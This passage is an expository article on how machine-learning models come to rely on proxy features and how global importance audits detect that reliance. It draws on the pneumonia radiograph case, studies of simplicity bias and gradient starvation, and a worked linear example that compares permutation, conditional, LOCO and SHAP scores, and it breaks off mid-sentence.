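# Detecting reliance on proxy features with global importance audits

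## Proxy features, shortcut learning and importance audits

A machine-learning model predicts a label, such as a diagnosis, from a set of input features. During training, it learns to use whatever features help with the prediction, including some, called proxies, that help only in the training data. A model that relies on a proxy can do well in testing and then fail in use. A common safeguard is a global importance audit, in which an auditor computes how much each feature matters to the trained model, ranks the features, and looks near the top of the list for any that should not be there.

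Chest radiographs supply a well-documented case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 34.2% of the films carried a pneumonia label, and at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center 1.2% did. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens often differ from one hospital to the next. Anyone who can recognise the token can therefore make a good guess at the diagnosis without looking at the lungs. A trivial rule that ranks the pooled films by hospital and ignores the image reaches an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative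 one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

A network trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new films from the same hospitals and 0.815 on films from the third system, in Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone, so a good part of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

Hospitals differ in many ways, so the drop in Indiana could have other causes. To isolate the effect of unequal pneumonia rates, the researchers drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied each hospital's share of the cases while keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The network scored higher on the training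 hospitals when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia. In Indiana, it scored lower with both cohorts that had a higher rate at Mount Sinai than with the balanced cohort.

The token's role is less certain than retellings suggest. The heat maps that highlight it come from a second network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. Even that network did not need the token, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The proxy is the film's origin, and the token is one of many parts of the image that reveal it.

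### Core, proxy and nuisance features

The definitions need two distributions, one that produces the training data and one that produces the cases the model meets at deployment. A core feature is one whose relation to the label holds in both. For the proxy, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a condition in terms of conditional independence (they use the word "spurious" for what is here a proxy):

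$$z_{\text{proxy}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{proxy}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ at deployment.}$$

During training, the proxy helps predict the label $y$ even when the core feature is already known. At deployment, it adds no information beyond the core feature. For example, suppose the core feature is the appearance of the lungs and the proxy is the hospital's token on the film. In the pooled training data, a faint shadow on a Mount Sinai film is more likely to have a pneumonia label than the same shadow on an NIH film. At a third hospital, where every film has the same kind of token, the token can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. A proxy may still correlate with the label at deployment, as long as the core feature accounts for the entire correlation.

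A nuisance feature carries no information about the label under either distribution, alone or in combination with other features. A column of random numbers is a simple example.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) finds no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature and describes three working ones: a feature that predicts well on familiar data but fails when the distribution shifts, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break. These definitions can classify the same feature differently. A cough does not cause pneumonia, so a strict causal reading would make it a shortcut, but the first definition would not, because coughing goes with pneumonia in every hospital. The two-distribution definition belongs with the first, and it matches what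 someone about to deploy a model has reason to worry about.

"Proxy" is also used in a different sense, for a stand-in for a protected attribute such as race or sex. A feature can be a proxy in both senses, like the name of a women's college on a résumé.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term shortcut learning to group failures that researchers had given separate names, among them dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. In shortcut learning, a model comes to rely on a proxy because the proxy works on the training distribution. (The paper's account of the pneumonia case conflates the two networks.) Models adopt some proxies much more readily than others, partly because some are easier to learn.

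### Why held-out data cannot reveal a proxy

The usual check on a model is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. This detects overfitting, where a model has memorised quirks of the training examples, but not reliance on a proxy, because a random split preserves the proxy's relation to the label in both the training and the held-out data.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. At least three rules fit the original data perfectly: shape, position, and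 the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more pictures with the same layout could not have revealed which rule the network had learned.

Choosing a model by its test accuracy can even mean choosing the wrong one. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem, given numerical summaries of that problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching those values without reordering them doesn't change which one does better, but it does change many of the summaries. On ordinary held-out problems, a model given all the summaries explained 85% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.85$), and a model given only the summaries that stretching doesn't change explained 45%. On stretched problems, the model with all the summaries explained 23%, while the restricted model still explained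 45%.

The stretched problems are an example of a shift test, which measures a trained model on data where the suspected proxy no longer tracks the label. A shift test gives direct evidence, but it requires identifying a possible proxy first and then obtaining suitable data. Collecting films from another hospital, for example, takes time and permissions. Importance audits are appealing largely because they need only the model and the data already at hand.

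### What the scores compute

Reliance is the degree to which a trained model's output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. A global importance score summarizes a feature's role over a whole dataset in one number. Many such scores exist, but not all of them measure reliance. Below, $f$ is the model, $Y$ the label, $X_j$ the feature in question, $X_{-j}$ the other features, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse.

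**Permutation importance** is the cheapest and probably the most familiar. One measures the model's loss on a dataset, shuffles the values of $X_j$ across the rows so that each row gets some other row's value, and measures the loss again with the same model:

$$\text{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

Here $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled column. Since a single shuffle is random, one averages over several. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses the ratio of the two losses instead of the difference and calls it model reliance. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling the feature does not change the loss, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles.

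Shuffling a feature is meant to break its association with the label, but it also breaks its associations with the other features, which can produce rows that could never occur. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Let $Y$ and $X_1$ be independent standard normal variables, let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, and let the model predict $X_1 - X_2$. On real rows the prediction is always zero and the expected squared loss is 1. After shuffling $X_1$ the loss is 3, so $X_1$ has a permutation importance of 2 although it contains no information about the label. The model does rely on $X_1$ in the sense defined above, since changing $X_1$ alone changes the output, but in real rows $X_1$ never changes without $X_2$.

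**Conditional permutation importance** uses the same formula but draws the new value $\tilde X_j$ from the distribution of $X_j$ given the other features in that row. The feature keeps its relation to the others and loses only the information about the label that they lack. In the example above, $X_2$ completely determines $X_1$, so the replacement equals the original and the score is zero. The practical difficulty is estimating that conditional distribution. *xplainfi*, a software package for these scores (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), offers four methods with different computational demands and assumptions. One treats the features as jointly normal, which is fast but rules out categorical features.

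**LOCO**, for "leave one covariate out", removes the feature before training. One fits the model a second time without $X_j$ and compares:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

LOCO uses a different model in each of its two terms. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) notes that this distinguishes it from the conditional score, which applies one fitted model in both. The second model, $f_{-j}$, can compensate for the missing feature by relying more on the others. LOCO therefore measures what the training procedure loses without the feature, which may differ considerably from how heavily the first model, the one intended for deployment, uses it. LOCO also takes a lot of compute, because it requires an extra training run for each feature.

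**Mean absolute SHAP** starts from single predictions. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who produced it together. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe the calculation: reveal the features of one case to the model one at a time, record how much the expected output moves as each appears, and average over every order in which the features could appear. Write $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With two features there are two orders, and feature 1 receives

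$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big).$$

Some invented numbers help. Suppose a pneumonia model outputs 0.10 on average. For one patient its expected output is 0.20 given only the token, 0.30 given only the state of the lungs, and 0.60 given both. The token's share is half of 0.10 plus half of 0.30, which is 0.20. By the same sum the lungs get 0.30, and the shares add up to the 0.50 by which this patient's prediction exceeds the average. The global score takes the size of each share, ignoring the sign, and averages it over the $n$ cases in the dataset:

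$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\phi_j(x^{(i)})\big|.$$

This calculation does not use the label, so Burk and colleagues separate it from the loss-based scores. It measures how much a feature changes the predictions, whether or not the change makes them more accurate.

**SAGE** applies the Shapley rule to the loss. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) define $v(S)$ as the reduction in loss when the model has the features in $S$ instead of none. The resulting scores add up to the model's total reduction in loss compared with its average prediction.

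Both Shapley scores require a choice about how to fill in the features outside $S$. One way is to draw them from their distribution given the known features. A feature that the model ignores can then earn credit because it carries information about one that the model uses. Covert and colleagues note this about SAGE and add that it may be desirable in some cases. The other way is to draw the missing features independently of the known ones. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) explains that this version of SAGE gives an unused feature a score of zero because each comparison changes only that feature, which doesn't affect the output. Two people who report "Shapley importance" for the same model may therefore disagree about whether an ignored feature matters.

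### The audit as a decision procedure

A score is only a list of numbers. To get from the list to a verdict, an auditor makes a series of choices:

1. **Score.** This alone can reorder the list. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features. Permutation importance and LOCO both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of data collection in the top six, but in different orders.
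2. **Data.** Usually these are held-out rows from the training distribution, because those are the rows available.
3. **Model.** The auditor can examine the one model that will go into use or average over several models from the same training procedure. Burk and colleagues treat these as separate targets, and an answer about the procedure need not hold for the particular model. Retraining also exposes ranking variance, the amount by which the order of the features changes from one training run or data sample to the next.
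4. **Cut-off.** After ranking the features, the auditor flags either the top $k$ or all those above a threshold. A top-$k$ rule always flags something, even when the model uses no proxy. A threshold can come from a significance test, and then an auditor with many features to test has to correct for the number of tests or expect some flags from chance alone.
5. **Judgement.** For each flagged feature, someone who knows the subject decides whether it is legitimate.

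An audit can miss a proxy that the model relies on, for instance because the proxy ranks sixth and the auditor reads only the top five features. It can also raise a false alarm, which means it flags a feature that the model does not rely on. Counting these errors requires knowing what the model relies on, and nobody fully knows that with real data. Much of the evidence about audits therefore comes from planted proxies, which experimenters add to the data so that they know the right answer in advance.

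One can in principle test whether a model relies on a feature by experimenting on the model. The last step, judging whether the feature's relation to the label will last, depends instead on the world in which the model will be used. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, draw a related distinction among the senses in which a feature can be irrelevant: the prediction function may ignore it, it may be statistically unrelated to the label, leaving it out may not reduce accuracy, or changing it may have no effect on the outcome. They show that under ordinary conditions, such as when features are correlated, a feature can be irrelevant in one sense but not in another. None of the scores above can establish whether the relation will last, because they are computed on data from the training distribution and use no information about the deployment distribution.

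The radiographs show how much this leaves to the person at step five. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable film was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one kind of film was archived with its colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). If an audit of a pneumonia model ranked "scanner type" near the top, the auditor would learn that the model probably uses it, but would still have to find out whether the hospital planned to move its machines.

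A correlation can also hold in every hospital and still be useless for the cases where the model is needed. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. X-rays that show the tube very often show the condition, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead. In an emergency department, the patients who most need the diagnosis don't have a tube yet, and the network might well classify them as healthy.

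## Experiments on when a model comes to rely on a proxy

Experiments show that a neural network can rely mainly on a proxy even when the core feature predicts the label better in the same training data.

To explain such cases, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature: predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. A large, bright token on a radiograph would probably be more available than a faint shadow on the lung, regardless of which better predicted pneumonia.

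### Predictivity and availability

Real features differ in both properties at once, so Hermann and colleagues built synthetic data in which they could set each one separately. Every example has a label $y$, either $-1$ or $+1$, and two underlying numbers, $z_s$ for the proxy and $z_c$ for the core feature:

$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\right).$$

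Both numbers tend to have the same sign as the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its number has the same sign as the label. The researchers kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and never set the proxy's higher than that.

The network does not receive the two numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 inputs that mixes them:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

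where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length one. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set availability. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the proxy account for more of the variation in the inputs, without changing how much it reveals about the label. In real data, a feature could have a large $\alpha$ because its values span a wide range or because many inputs repeat it.

Some use of the proxy is legitimate here, since it adds information in the training data. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, for instance, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the proxy. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how far a network departs from the optimal classifier. They recorded the network's decisions on a grid of 900 test points, pairing every value of $z_s$ with every value of $z_c$. A reliance score compares how closely the decisions follow the sign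 of each feature, and ranges from $-1$ (core feature only) to $+1$ (proxy only). The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's.

When the two features were equally predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on whichever was more available. If the gap in availability was large enough, it relied more on the proxy even when the proxy was less predictive. One plotted network had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

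The architecture also affected the bias. Adding layers increased it when the proxy was 64 times as available as the core feature and had a predictivity of 0.85. The researchers also compared networks that differed only in their activation function, the operation applied between layers, with the two features equally predictive. Linear networks stayed close to the optimal classifier, while networks with the usual non-linear functions, ReLU and tanh, did not. A single non-linear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias.

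Hermann and colleagues also proved, for very wide two-layer networks, that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their availability, whereas a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha_i \mu_i$. For example, if the proxy's two class averages lie half as far apart as the core feature's, the ReLU network is more sensitive to the proxy once the proxy's scale is more than double the core feature's. The proof for ReLU networks uses a quadratic approximation in place of the exact description of the network and assumes little spread within each class. The two features' sensitivities first differ in a ninth derivative, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

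The same pattern appears in images. The researchers drew a circle whose colour encoded the proxy and a square whose colour encoded the core feature, then trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on these images. Enlarging the circle increased the bias towards the proxy. With a circle four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the proxy even when the proxy was the poorer predictor.

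The researchers then used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs combined with land or water backgrounds. The kind of bird matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted, both by much more than for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey all improved accuracy on the conflicting images. None of these changes made the background less predictive in the training data, so predictivity alone can't explain the improvement.

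In tabular data, differences in range between columns are a source of availability that is easy to remove, and analysts often do so by rescaling every column to the same spread before training a network. Rescaling does not remove redundancy, however. A hospital's identity, for example, may show up in a dozen columns.

### Simplicity bias

A feature may be easy to use because of its scale, or because a simple rule links it to the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure the simplicity of this rule by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. A feature is simple if one cut-off separates the classes. In their complex features, the two classes occupy alternating bands, so a five-band feature needs four cut-offs.

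One of their datasets has one simple feature and 49 five-band features, and each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values with random draws from its own distribution, which is essentially the shuffle used in permutation importance. Randomising the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomising all 49 five-band features together did not change the classifications, and the networks' raw outputs stayed practically the same. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a wide fully connected network still used only the simple feature when there were 249 five-band features.

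The networks could have learned the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and trained again on the same number of examples, accuracy was still 100%.

They also proved that this happens in a small case, a network with one hidden layer. Its simple feature is $-1$ for one class and $+1$ for the other. Its complex feature is 0 for one class and either $-1$ or $+1$ for the other. The early steps of training suggest why the simple feature wins:

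1. Every example pushes the simple feature's weight in the same direction, so that weight grows quickly.
2. Examples with the complex feature at $-1$ and at $+1$ push its weight in opposite directions, and examples at 0 don't push it at all. The pushes nearly cancel.
3. The network soon classifies almost every example correctly from the simple feature, and little error remains to drive further learning.

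With $d$ input features, the simple feature's weight ends up larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, while the complex feature's weight stays near its random starting value.

An experiment with unequally predictive features is more troubling for audits. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict only 95% of labels, and combined it with seven-band features that each predicted 100%. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Randomising the noisy feature reduced the accuracy of all six to about 50%, so they were relying only on the least predictive feature in the dataset. An extensive search over learning rates and other training settings didn't change this. On their datasets, neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarially altered inputs made the models use the complex features.

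Experiments on images are closer to practice but still artificial. Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits on top of photographs, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them told the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

How far this extends to ordinary data depends on whether real proxies are simple, as Shah and colleagues hypothesize. It is hard to count the cut-offs needed for "looks like a Mount Sinai film". Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute earlier work's reliance on constructed datasets to the lack of a general definition of a feature. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

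### Gradient starvation

A separate line of research studies the third step above, where learning stops because little error remains. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term gradient starvation for when features that occur in many examples slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general account for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

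With this loss, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the network's output has magnitude $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Early in training, $p$ is near 0.5, so the magnitude is about 0.5. Suppose the network learns the proxy first and uses it to reach $p = 0.99$ on most examples. The magnitude for each of those examples is then 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was. Even if all of these examples also contain the core feature, their gradients are now too small for the network to learn it.

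Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect with points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the two classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, several common forms of regularisation, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

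Their formal definition describes the network at the end of training. Let $s_1$ be the strength of feature 1 and let $z_2^*$ be how much the trained network responds to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

which means that strengthening the first feature lowers the final response to the second. They proved that this holds for two features of unequal strength that overlap in the training examples, assuming a very wide network and a label with two classes. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability, so the theorem can't separate a feature that predicts well from one that is merely easy to extract.

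The problem can also arise without cross-entropy. Hermann and colleagues found a bias in networks trained with squared error, and the proof by Shah and colleagues uses a third loss. Gradients also shrink under those losses once the network fits its examples, so a similar process may be responsible.

Gradient starvation does no harm if the dominant feature keeps the same relation to the label at deployment. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that it may even help in that case, because it stops the network from fitting weaker features that would lead to overfitting.

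### An account from evolutionary game theory

All these accounts leave open whether a network that starts out relying on a proxy can later move away from it. Li and colleagues address this question with a model from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population according to their success.

Their measure of reliance uses pairs of examples on which two features conflict. One set of pairs, $\Omega_{\text{proxy}}$, differs in the proxy but agrees in the core feature. The other set, $\Omega_{\text{core}}$, differs in the core feature but agrees in the proxy. For each set they compute how often the model gives both examples the same prediction, minus how often the two examples have the same true label:

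$$S_k = \Pr\big(f(X_i) = f(X_j)\big) - \Pr\big(Y_i = Y_j\big), \qquad (X_i, X_j) \in \Omega_k.$$

The shortcut bias is $(S_{\text{core}} - S_{\text{proxy}})/2$. Suppose the label depends on which digit is in a picture and the proxy is the digit's colour. A model that uses only colour gives different predictions to a red and a green example of the same class, so $S_{\text{proxy}} = -1$. It gives the same prediction to two red examples of different classes, so $S_{\text{core}} = +1$, and the bias is 1. For a model that uses only the digit, both terms are zero. To use the measure, the auditor must already know both features. The measure also fails if the two features agree in every example, because the data then has no conflicting pairs.

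The theory treats each training example as a player with two strategies, which are to push the network towards the part that recognises the core feature or towards the part that recognises the proxy. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss after an update. In the next round, more examples adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, and a few switch at random. Under the theory's assumptions, all examples end up with the proxy strategy if each update averages over the whole dataset, but with the core strategy if each update uses a small random batch. This is because batches vary, so an example's payoff depends on the mix in its own batch rather than on the dataset average.

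Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. Colour explained 25.4% of the variation in the pixels, and digit class explained 16.6%. The network learned colour first, and the digit became dominant later in training. Smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour, and random noise in the images increased it. After full-batch training, the gradients of individual examples still grouped by colour, whereas with batches of 128 they grouped by digit class.

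Evidence for the theory is limited. It assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features and that these parts do not interfere with each other. To support this, the researchers examined one network trained on a very simple task and found three neurons for the digit and one for colour among the 32 in its last hidden layer. They also cite higher test accuracy with small batches (98.06% against 97.10%), but they measured it on ordinary held-out data, which can't reveal reliance on colour. The more useful finding for an auditor is that batch size, which people often choose for convenience, can change how strongly a model relies on a proxy.

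### A test on tabular models

Most of this work concerns neural networks on images or artificial vectors. But importance audits are common on tables with named columns, where people often use other kinds of model. *Table2Image* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of model while evaluating its own, which converts each row into a small image before classifying it.

They ran a shift test with a planted proxy, adding one synthetic column to each of 16 public datasets. In the training rows, this column gave the correct label with a set probability, from 60% to 100%, and a random wrong label otherwise. In the test rows, they filled it with random labels, so a model that relied only on this column would be guessing. They also multiplied the column by 0.5, 1 or 2 to vary its availability, an idea they took from Hermann and colleagues.

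The table gives average accuracy on the original data and in the harshest setting, where the synthetic column matched every training label and had a multiplier of 2. The table's last column shows how much a model's predictions changed when the researchers drew the synthetic column again, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over all settings.

| Model | Original accuracy | Harshest setting | Drop | Instability |
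| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small neural network | 0.868 | 0.718 | 0.150 | 0.197 |
| Table2Image | 0.876 | 0.721 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Support vector machine | 0.833 | 0.672 | 0.161 | 0.288 |
| TabTransformer | 0.837 | 0.646 | 0.191 | 0.267 |
| XGBoost | 0.843 | 0.460 | 0.383 | 0.309 |

XGBoost, a widely used method that builds decision trees in sequence, lost by far the most. A likely reason is that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first trees split on a column that matches every label, they leave hardly any errors for later trees to correct with other columns. The process resembles gradient starvation, though XGBoost is not a neural network.

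The differences were already visible with weaker proxies. On average, XGBoost and the support vector machine lost three points of accuracy once the column matched about 76% of training labels. The small neural network didn't lose that much accuracy until the match reached about 85%. Deep non-linear networks were therefore not the most vulnerable models here, although Hermann and colleagues present shortcut bias as a basic trait of such networks.

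However, the two sets of results measure different things. Lee and colleagues recorded how much accuracy a model lost, but did not compare the model to an optimal classifier. A column that matches every training label is the best predictor in the training data, and those data contain no evidence that it is unreliable. The large drop for XGBoost shows how much it relied on the column, but not how much of that reliance came from availability.

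### Why correlations in the dataset are not enough

Searching the training data for suspicious features and ranking them by how well they predict the label is a poor substitute for auditing the model. In the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues, such a ranking would put the core feature first, even though a deep network could rely mainly on the proxy. In the experiments with stacked digits and vehicles, the networks did not use the photographs at all, though the ranking would flag them as strong predictors.

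Another problem is that the ranking of features depends on the choice of statistic. In the dataset with the noisy simple feature, a measure of predictive accuracy would rank that feature last. An ordinary correlation coefficient would rank it first, because the classes alternate along the other features, so their linear correlation with the label is close to zero. The feature it ranks first happens to be the one the networks used, but the coefficient is calculated from the data alone, so it would give the same ranking for any other model trained on that data, whichever feature the model used.

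A dataset statistic has the same value for every model trained on that dataset, so it cannot explain why some of those models rely on a proxy more than others. When Hermann and colleagues changed the depth and the activation function but kept the data fixed, the bias changed. Batch size also had an effect in the coloured-digit experiments, and the five models in the table lost very different amounts of accuracy on the same datasets.

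Retraining without the suspected feature, as LOCO does, can also mislead. In the dataset where all 50 features are perfect predictors, the simple feature's LOCO score would be about zero, because a network trained without it also reaches 100% accuracy. In the noisy version, the score would be negative, because retraining without the feature raises accuracy from about 95% to 100%. In both cases, shuffling the feature reduces the original network's accuracy to chance.

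## Theory: what each importance score says about a proxy

A network can rely entirely on a feature whose LOCO score is zero, as in the earlier dataset with 50 perfect predictors. The invented example below uses a model small enough to solve by hand, which makes it easier to see why scores conflict like this. Its numbers were calculated for this text.

### One core feature and one proxy

Let $Y$ be how ill a patient is, $C$ a blood measurement and $P$ the number of tests the doctor ordered, all rescaled to have mean 0. The label $Y$ has variance 1, and each feature equals the label plus independent noise:

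$$C = Y + N_C, \quad \mathrm{Var}(N_C) = 1, \qquad\qquad P = Y + N_P, \quad \mathrm{Var}(N_P) = \tfrac14.$$

Doctors at the training hospital order more tests for sicker patients, so $P$ is the better guide to illness there. Least squares, which picks the weights with the lowest mean squared error, gives

$$f(C, P) = \tfrac16 C + \tfrac23 P,$$

with an error of 1/6, or 0.167. No other linear model does better on the training distribution. The preference for $P$ is therefore not a bias of the kind that Hermann and colleagues measured, because the optimal predictor has it too.

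Now suppose that the model goes to a hospital where the number of tests depends only on which doctor is on duty. $P$ keeps its variance of 1.25 but becomes independent of $Y$ and $C$. The error then has a core part and a proxy part:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \tfrac16 C)^2\big]}_{0.722} + \underbrace{\big(\tfrac23\big)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(P)}_{0.556} = 1.278.$$

The core part is large because the model gives $C$ too little weight. A model refitted on $C$ alone would predict $C/2$ and have an error of 0.5, so the low weight adds 0.222 to the error. The proxy part is noise that $P$ now adds to every prediction. The model's total error is above 1, which is the error the hospital would get by predicting the average for every patient.

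### Four scores for the same model

Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the permutation importance of a feature with weight $\beta_j$ is $2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$. Shuffling moves each prediction by $\beta_j$ times the difference between two independent draws of the feature, and that difference has variance $2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$. The cross term is zero because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with the features. For $P$ this gives $2 \times \tfrac49 \times 1.25 = 1.111$.

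Conditional permutation importance has the same form but uses only the part of $P$'s variance that the other features can't predict. Given $C$, the variance of $P$ falls from 1.25 to 0.75, and the score falls to 0.667. Refitting the model without $P$ raises the error by 0.333 to 0.5, so the LOCO score is 0.333.

When missing features are drawn independently of the known ones, a feature's SHAP share in a linear model is its weight times its value, which here is $\tfrac23 P$. If the variables are normal, the average absolute value of that share is 0.798 times its standard deviation.

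| Score on training data | $P$ | $C$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation importance | 1.111 | 0.111 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.667 | 0.067 |
| LOCO | 0.333 | 0.033 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.595 | 0.188 |

All four scores rank the proxy $P$ first, so an auditor who knew that test counts were suspect would catch it with any of them. $P$ leads by a factor of ten on the first three scores. It leads by a factor of only about three, the square root of ten, on SHAP, because SHAP doesn't square the change in the prediction.

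LOCO is half the conditional score for both features. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that this holds generally under squared error when the model is the true regression function, which gives the average label for each combination of features.

### What the scores forecast

The permutation importance of $P$ equals the rise in loss at the new hospital, $1.278 - 0.167 = 1.111$, because shuffling $P$ in the training data gives the same distribution as the new hospital's data. In both, test counts keep their old spread but are independent of everything else. The equality holds for any model and any loss, as long as deployment changes only $P$ and changes it in this way.

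A proxy can also fail in other ways:

| What happens to $P$ at deployment | Error | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 0.167 | 0 |
| Every patient gets the average number of tests | 0.722 | 0.556 |
| $P$ keeps its relation to $C$ but adds nothing about $Y$ | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| $P$ becomes independent of $Y$ and $C$ | 1.278 | 1.111 |
| $P$ reverses sign | 2.389 | 2.222 |

The second row resembles the hospital where every radiograph has the same token. The third row is the shift whose effect conditional permutation importance predicts. Doctors order tests based on the blood measurement, so the count is still correlated with illness but adds no information about it beyond $C$. The three middle rows all satisfy Tanaka and colleagues' condition for a proxy, which requires only that $P$ add no information at deployment once $C$ is known.

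The last row does not satisfy this condition. If the sickest patients go straight to treatment and have few tests, the count is as informative as before, but this model uses it in the wrong direction. Tanaka and colleagues nevertheless use a reversed correlation in their introductory example of shortcut learning. In the last row, the loss rises by twice the permutation importance, so the score isn't an upper limit on the damage. More generally, if the covariance of $P$ with both $Y$ and $C$ changes from 1 to $a$ while its variance stays the same, the loss rises by $1.111(1-a)$.

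LOCO is useful for a different decision, whether to remove the proxy before deployment. Removing $P$ raises the error by 0.333 if $P$ would have kept working. Keeping $P$ raises it by 1.111 if $P$ becomes independent of everything else. The model without $P$ therefore has the lower expected error if the chance of $P$ becoming independent exceeds $0.333/1.111$, or 30%. The scores provide the two error increases, but estimating that chance requires knowledge of the hospital.

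### Copies of the proxy

Real tables often hold the same information in several columns. Suppose the training data contain $k$ identical copies of $P$ and the model shares the weight equally among them, as it would with a small penalty on squared weights. Each copy has weight $\tfrac{2}{3k}$, and its permutation importance is

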